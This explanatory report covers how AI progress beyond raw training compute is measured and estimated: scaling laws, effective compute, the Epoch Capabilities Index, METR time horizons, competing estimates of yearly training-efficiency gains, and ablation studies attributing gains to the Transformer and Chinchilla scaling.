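# Less Visible Drivers of AI Progress and How They Are Measured and Forecast

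## What besides larger training runs makes AI models better

The artificial intelligence (AI) models behind chatbots and coding assistants have improved quickly since the late 2010s. The best-known reason is that developers train them with far more computing power. Developers have also found better training methods, gathered and generated better data, added new stages of training and let finished models work longer on each problem. AI systems now also do some of the research that leads to their successors. These other causes are harder to observe than computing power, so researchers mostly infer the size of their effects, using a handful of concepts.

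### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Compute is the arithmetic a computer performs to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next piece of text in a very large body of data, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct piece slightly more probable. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a system that reasons and carries out tasks. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces behavior that scored well. Running the finished model, called inference, also uses compute, and uses much more when the model reasons at length before answering.

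Pretraining loss is a pretrained model's average error on text it has not seen. To calculate it, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then average the results. A loss of 2.5 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 12 equally likely continuations, since e^2.5 is about 12. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

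Loss falls with compute in a regular way. The simplest formula for this, a scaling law, is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, A and a are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. E is a floor: some of what people write is unpredictable, and no amount of compute removes that part of the error. The second term shrinks as compute grows, and the exponent a sets the pace.

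With invented values of E = 1.5, A = 1 and a = 0.15, and compute counted in multiples of a small reference run, one unit of compute gives a loss of 2.50, ten units give 2.21, a hundred give 2.00 and a thousand give 1.85. Every tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor, E, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less. These constants apply to one training recipe and one kind of data. A developer who changes either gets new constants, which is how the less visible drivers enter the formula.

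### Progress as a residual

Outsiders can often make a fair estimate of compute because it depends on physical hardware. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Developers frequently keep the inputs to this calculation private, but no similar calculation exists at all for a training recipe or a dataset.

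Companies guard their training methods closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually wide access when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This motive makes sense because a rival can copy a method far more cheaply than a data centre. Anthropic concedes that outsiders cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and where its compute goes, but these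 figures do not describe its training methods.

So researchers work backwards, much as economists do with productivity. Economists can count workers and machines but not know-how, so they usually estimate how much of a country's growth comes from extra labour and capital, and attribute the rest to productivity. If output grows by 3% and the extra inputs explain 2 percentage points, they attribute the remaining point to productivity. For AI, the measured input is compute. If a new model performs as well as the old recipe would have with 12 times the old compute, but its developer used only 4 times as much, something other than compute accounts for the remaining factor of 3.

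A residual of this kind also includes mistakes. If the developer actually used 6 times the compute, the unexplained factor drops to 2. Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, causes a subtler error. A researcher writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, points out that analysts typically count only the small model's training compute, so the larger model's contribution appears as a gain in efficiency. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests, which increases the residual even though the model has not improved much at anything else.

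The factor of 3 in the example is a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to get the same result without the improvement. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. The new recipe needs a third of the compute for the same result, so each unit counts as three. In the invented scaling law, the new recipe lowers the loss at one unit of compute from 2.50 to 2.35, which the old recipe would need three units to reach. A developer who adopts the new recipe and also trains with ten times the compute has 30 units of effective compute and a loss of about 2.10.

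One number is enough only if the improvement helps small and large training runs equally. A recipe may instead raise the exponent, a. If a went from 0.15 to 0.16 in the example, the gain would be nil at one unit of compute, a factor of 1.36 at a hundred units and 2.5 at a million. This is a scale-dependent improvement, and a gain quoted for it means little unless the amount of compute is also given. Distillation also fits the concept poorly because, as the same researcher notes in Epoch AI's newsletter, it lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but not a higher level with the same compute.

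Over the years, gains like these add up to software progress, which is the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from algorithms, data or both. Algorithmic progress is the part due to the architecture, the training recipe and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Many sources mix the two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the training compute needed for the same capability falls to about a sixth each year, and they credit this to "better software". In the abstract of the full paper, Ho and colleagues write of "algorithmic efficiency" instead. The researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, who gives a personal view, thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer because better data may account for most of the gain.

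### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss only covers pretraining, so calculating a residual for finished models requires another measure of capability. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, quickly become less useful. A benchmark can't distinguish between weak models if it is so hard that they all score near zero, or between strong models if it is so easy that they all score near 100%.

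The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale. The method resembles item response theory, the statistics of school testing, which estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. Ho and colleagues use the formula

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α is a slope that differs between benchmarks. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability gives 73%, two more give 88%, and one less gives 27%.

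The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairings. The team estimated the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that most closely reproduce those scores. Overlaps in the data connect models that have no benchmark in common. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and takes each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. Some of a model's rating may therefore come from extra compute at inference.

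The capability and difficulty numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to all of them leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The 2025 paper set the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande to zero, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and states every other model's uncertainty relative to these two.

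Differences between models' scores carry information, but less than they seem to. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But that equality comes from the S-curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% is the same step as a rise from 73% to 88%. A curve of another shape would change the spacing between models but mostly keep their ranking.

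A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

### The time horizon

METR chose human working time as its unit, which needs less explaining. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is normally an average of the times taken by people who succeeded at it. For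 29% of the tasks, however, METR had to rely on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

Each model attempts each task several times, and an analyst fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives it as

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 the odds of success are simply h to t. A model with a four-hour horizon then completes 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It is nearly the same formula as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. What differs is that t comes from timing people, whereas the ECI's difficulties come out of the fit.

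A time horizon of two hours does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours or do any two-hour job. Models are typically several times faster than a person on tasks they complete, and their success varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they resemble work for a new freelancer more than work for someone who knows the project. Horizons can be very different outside software. In a list of limitations from METR (2026), one of the method's main authors puts them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use.

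Individual horizons are also imprecise. The same list gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, METR found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve gave horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. In one check, the analyst edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and its horizon surprisingly fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later.

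The trend across models is more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test with the available data whether more skilled people had worked on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

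Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal steps in difficulty. METR assumed that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, instead estimated the shape of the curve from the data and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On this curve, moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks adds much less difficulty than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, which is a good reason to take the flat stretch seriously.

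Later comparisons are limited because a time horizon describes a model at one inference budget. METR cautions that scores at a fixed budget become less useful when a model would keep improving with a larger one. Task sets also become less reliable as models improve. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its existing set. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

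The ECI and the time horizon track each other closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. Epoch AI reported that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Steady growth on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon, so people who disagree about whether AI progress is linear or exponential may be describing the same models.

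### The drivers

Apart from a larger training run, AI models can improve through:

- changes to the architecture, the optimiser and the training recipe
- better training data, including data that other models generate
- reinforcement learning and other post-training
- more inference-time compute, for longer reasoning or repeated attempts
- cheaper inference, which lets users buy more of that compute for the same money
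- more research, as companies run more experiments and AI systems take over part of the work

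## How fast training efficiency has improved, estimated from past models

Most of these drivers appear in public data as a decline over time in the training compute developers need to reach a given capability. Researchers have estimated the yearly rate of this decline from records of past models, using two methods.

The simpler method fixes a level of capability, such as a certain score on a test. The analyst lists the release date and training compute of every model that reaches the score, then keeps only those that reached it with less compute than any model before them. The analyst plots the compute of these models (on a logarithmic scale) against time and draws a line through the points. The slope of the line is the rate of software progress.

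The alternative is to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and release date, using all the models at once, whatever their scores. The date stands in for the quality of the software, so any improvement that compute does not explain counts as software progress. This method uses much more of the data, but the estimate will be wrong if the formula is.

Some researchers report efficiency gains as halving times and others as yearly factors. If the compute requirement halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) in a year. A halving time of 16 months corresponds to a factor of 1.7 a year, 8 months to 2.8, and 2 months to 64.

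### From AlexNet to language models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown applied the fixed-level method to image recognition. Their level was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and measured how much compute each one used to match AlexNet. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per picture, the number of training pictures, and the number of passes through them.

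By 2019, a network called EfficientNet-b0 could match the 2012 network AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made computer chips only 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. Progress was faster in machine translation, where a 2017 system matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute.

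Even this fairly clean measurement depends on arbitrary details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. They also changed how quickly the training adjustments shrank, which often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. They still thought 44 was probably too low, because it leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible.

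The choice of performance level matters even more, and can change the estimated pace about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. If the level is easy, an old method can reach it with a little more compute, so better software seems to contribute little. If it is very hard, the old method might need an impossible amount of compute, so software seems to contribute nearly everything. Epoch's researchers instead fitted a formula to about a hundred image-recognition models and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

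Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They began with a scaling law that has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date, Y:

N_eff = N·e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(d(Y − Y₀))

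Here Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are growth rates the team estimated from the data. A model published later therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really had. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

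The team gathered results for more than 400 models on standard collections of English text, and had complete information for about 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. It compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. The preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.4). This became the standard figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, taken from a 2024 study.

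The main weakness of these estimates is that software and compute improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies that better software had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute, but Ho and colleagues found no gain that large between any two models in their data. They also could not separate better data from better use of the same data, so their "algorithmic progress" includes both.

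### An estimate from benchmark scores

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with the capability scores that underlie the ECI instead of loss. They assumed that a model's capability, C, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, F:

C = k·log F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with k·log F lower by Δb, so log F falls by Δb/k. With natural logarithms, the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

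The team estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, where only compute should differ. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. The team then calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. Training efficiency therefore improved by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

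Frontier models, the most capable ones, improved by about 0.55 units a year, and by these numbers better software accounts for a little over half of that. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest training runs.

The factor of 6 is much less certain than it looks, because k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small differences in k produce large differences in the result. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a yearly factor of about 4, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives about 20. A lower k means compute appears to help less, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to software. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

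When they instead estimated k from all models with known compute, the yearly factor fell to about 3, but this method probably overstates k because newer models had both more compute and better software. A regression on compute and date gave a factor of 20. The fixed-level method gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

### Catching up with earlier models

The highest estimates come from the fixed-level method. One is from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Scher set levels five points apart on this index and drew a line through the record-holders at each level.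 At the median level, training efficiency improved by a factor of 16 per year. An average with weights that Scher chose by judgement gave 57, which he rounded to 60.

A critic objected that two models drove this result, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a level of capability, almost any competently trained model that reaches it later will seem to show a large gain in efficiency. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, matched Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute, and nobody thinks training methods improved that much in a week.

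When Scher reran the analysis without these models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable because the results for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. Scher agreed that no exact figure deserves much confidence, but pointed out that most levels showed much faster progress than the factor of 3 he had previously believed.

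The median of 16 is a better number to use than the weighted average of 57, because leaving out just the level with the factor of 30,000 would reduce the average to about 25.

| Estimate | Models | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Fixed level | 1.7 | Not given |
| Epoch AI | About 100 image-recognition models | Formula | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
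| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Formula, using loss | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, mostly since 2023 | Formula, using benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed levels | 16 (median) | 2–30,000 for single levels |

### Differences between laboratories

The formula in the 2024 paper treats all models from the same date as if they had equally good software. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories consider how good their methods are when choosing how much compute and data to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Parker Whitfill, 2025) showed that this can bias the estimate in either direction.

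If laboratories with weak methods compensate with very large training runs, as Meta and xAI may have done, the data will contain many large runs with mediocre results. The fit will then underestimate the effect of scale and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which overstates software progress. If the best laboratories also have the largest runs, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of their skill to scale and underestimate software progress.

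The bias could be large. The estimated rate of progress in the use of data is the improvement per year divided by β, the exponent on data in the scaling law. In controlled experiments, where the training method stays the same, β is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from historical data. If the experiments are right and nothing else changes, the estimated rate is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for many other reasons. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the sign of the correlation between quality and scale.

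A ninefold correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the eight-month halving time to six years, which is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho, the first author of both language-model papers, estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter that this comparison implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. The estimate is clearly biased, but probably by much less than a factor of nine.

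The 2025 method avoids part of the problem because it measures the benefit of compute within model families that share a recipe. However, its results depend entirely on 12 models from one company.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It estimates a level of efficiency for each major developer, separate from the progress that all developers share. Compared with small developers, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

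With these differences separated out, shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. This doesn't fully answer Whitfill's objection, since a developer's methods can also change over time, but it suggests that yearly gains of several-fold are not just an artefact of comparing different laboratories.

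### Missing compute and inflated scores

Benchmark scores reflect everything a developer did to a model, including reinforcement learning, but the compute figures cover mostly pretraining and leave out much of the compute used for reinforcement learning. If a developer used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, the true total would be twice the recorded one. If that change happened within a single year, an apparent factor of 6 for that year would really be 3. Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in his data, but Grok 4 is an exception, and reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. The 2024 estimate has the opposite problem because it uses only loss and so misses the gains from post-training.

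Distillation also hides the larger model's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis, and including them lowered their estimate of the yearly efficiency gain only from 6x to 5x. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so this comparison may miss some of its effect. Ho thinks OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

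Tuning models to benchmarks probably matters less. Ho and colleagues compared capability scores from benchmarks that leading developers publicize with scores from other benchmarks. The publicized benchmarks gave scores 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the whole gap had opened over two years and inflated every score, removing it would lower the yearly factor only from about 6 to about 4. The test can't detect tuning that raises scores on all benchmarks without making models more useful in practice.

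### Current best guesses

In February 2026, Ho estimated software progress at about 10 times a year, counting all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He argues for rapid progress on the grounds that several different approaches support it, although they share much of the same data and many of the same weaknesses.

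Ho also gives a reason to doubt his estimate of a tenfold improvement each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at that rate training would have become about a million times more efficient, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. He attributes the improvement to better data and a few changes whose benefit grows with scale.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a lower figure. It pools four estimates to get a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave priority to an estimate based on the price of running models because he wanted to know how much work a fixed stock of chips could do. The pool also includes the 2024 result but neither of the higher estimates from December 2025. The individual estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and in his model this disagreement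 is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself.

Most of this evidence is consistent with training efficiency improving by a factor of at least 2 a year. The case for a factor of 10 or more depends mainly on recent benchmark scores, and therefore on compute figures that omit an unknown amount of post-training and distillation.

### Frontier progress and catch-up

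The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability after some model has first reached it. Frontier progress is the contribution of better software to the most capable models, which matters for predicting how much those models would improve if compute stopped growing.

Catch-up is easier to measure, since both the first model and the later models that matched it with less compute exist. It is also likely to be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable, can often read about the methods and can train on the first model's outputs. The first developer may also have used more compute than necessary. None of these advantages is evidence that the leader could reach a new level of capability with less compute.

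Hernandez and Brown defined frontier progress in terms of the compute developers would have needed to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 methods. Nobody trained models that large with 2012 methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

The estimate also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) contrasts the extra compute that old methods would need to match new results with the compute that new methods save in matching old ones. The two are equal only if an improvement cuts compute by the same factor at every scale. The invented recipe from the previous section raised the exponent from 0.15 to 0.16. The old recipe would need 2.5 times the compute to match the new one's run at a million units, but the new recipe cuts the compute needed to match the old one's run at a hundred units by a factor of only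 1.3.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Below the frontier, however, they found that the least compute any major developer used to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold during the period they studied.

The catch-up rate matters more to a government worried about a dangerous capability, because it determines how soon developers with less compute can reach that capability. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs. If the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of 3 each year, a training run of 10^25 FLOPs would be enough after about two years. With a factor of 10 it would take one year, and with a factor of 60, less than seven months.

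## Which changes to architecture and training produced the gains

Records of past models show roughly how fast training became more efficient, but not which inventions were responsible. Researchers can test which ones were by retraining old and new designs side by side. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account, change by change, for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for about a decade of research.

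### Removing one part at a time

The team began with ablations, which involve removing one part of a working model, or replacing it with its older equivalent, and retraining the model to measure how much that part contributed. The team expressed each part's contribution as a compute-equivalent gain.

The test model was a Transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models have used since about 2018, with only 3.6 million parameters. The team set a target loss of 5.3, which every version could reach, and tried several learning rates (the size of the training adjustments) for each version.

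| Newer part | Older part | What it controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | How units inside the network turn input into output | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | Keeping internal values in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | How far each parameter moves at each step | 1.67 |
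| Cosine schedule | Earlier schedules | How the learning rate shrinks during training | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes alone doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The team built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, encoding, normalization and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. From the design that preceded the Transformer to the modern version, the predicted gain is 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

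The likely reason is that the parts of a modern model work better together. Removing one makes the others less effective, so separate ablations count some of the same loss more than once. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T. The size of the shortfall is less certain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs gave 2.7 for the same comparison, much closer to the prediction.

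These changes explain very little of the historical gain. Multiplying in published estimates of 2x for mixture-of-experts (another architecture), 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces brings the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The team's explanation is that the largest gains depend on scale, so an experiment on a tiny model misses most of them. The main example is the move from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which earlier language models used, to the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones, and it can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

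Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

old method: L − E = A·C^(−a)

new method: L − E = B·C^(−b)

The fitted exponents were a = 0.067 for the LSTM and b = 0.093 for the Transformer. To get the compute-equivalent gain, suppose the old method uses compute C, and let C′ be the compute with which the new method reaches the same loss. Then B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a), which gives C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b). Dividing C by C′ gives

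gain = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

The first factor is a constant, so the gain grows with compute whenever b is larger than a. With the measured exponents, it grows as C^0.28.

The measurements fit this. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. An LSTM needs about 100 times more compute to get from the first loss to the second, and 100^0.28 is 3.6, almost exactly the ratio of 29 to 7.9.

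When plotted against time, this growth looks like invention. Suppose the gain grows as C^0.3, and a developer adopts the Transformer and then quadruples its compute every year, which is close to the historical pace for notable models. The gain over the LSTM rises each year by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5. After six years it has risen 12-fold without any change to the method. The real effect may be a little larger, because C is the compute of the old method. In terms of the compute developers use for the new method, the exponent is b/a − 1, or 0.39.

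The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the team treats the changes since 2017 as independent of scale. This approximation is reasonable, but even this small difference would add a factor of about 1.6 if it held over five orders of magnitude of compute.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) to enlarge the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Their experiments used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and used the same number of learning-rate warmup steps for every run size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who named their model Chinchilla, found that parameters and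 tokens should grow at about the same rate.

For a run of 10^23 FLOPs, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens under the Kaplan rule, and about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. The Chinchilla version would reach the Kaplan version's loss with about a seventh of the compute. At 10^20 FLOPs, the two rules perform almost equally well. This helps explain why the mistake went uncorrected for two years, because it had little effect until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

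This gain is calculated rather than measured. The calculation assumes that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that developers followed first one rule and then the other, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule, if any, the developer followed.

### The reconstructed total

At about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the compute typical of notable models in 2023, the reconstruction multiplies three gains for a total of about 3,360. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, still trained by the Kaplan rule, gives a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction gives a factor of 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes together, mostly mixture-of-experts, give 2.6.

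Because the factors multiply, the team compares their logarithms. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes (352 × 3.7) account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 works out to a factor of 2.1 a year, compared with 2.8 for the estimate the team wanted to explain. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, many small inventions or errors in the exponents.

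The total has changed a lot between versions of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, still gives a figure of 21,400, which would have explained nearly all of the historical gain. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 in an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML. The share from scale-dependent changes stayed close to 90%, so it is more robust than the total.

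A sensitivity test in the current version shows how strongly the total depends on the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. If that difference is up to 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOPs, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two big changes account for most of the gain throughout that range.

The experiments are also very small. The final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 FLOPs, so the 2023 figure extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale. Better tuning might also give the LSTM a steeper curve, which would shrink the gain. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues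 found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They did test a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the single-layer version at every size.

Ho, writing in early 2026, raises the different objection that gains from scaling up can't explain recent progress, because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

### The choice of reference method

The measured rate of progress from a scale-dependent gain depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts and grow larger every year. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

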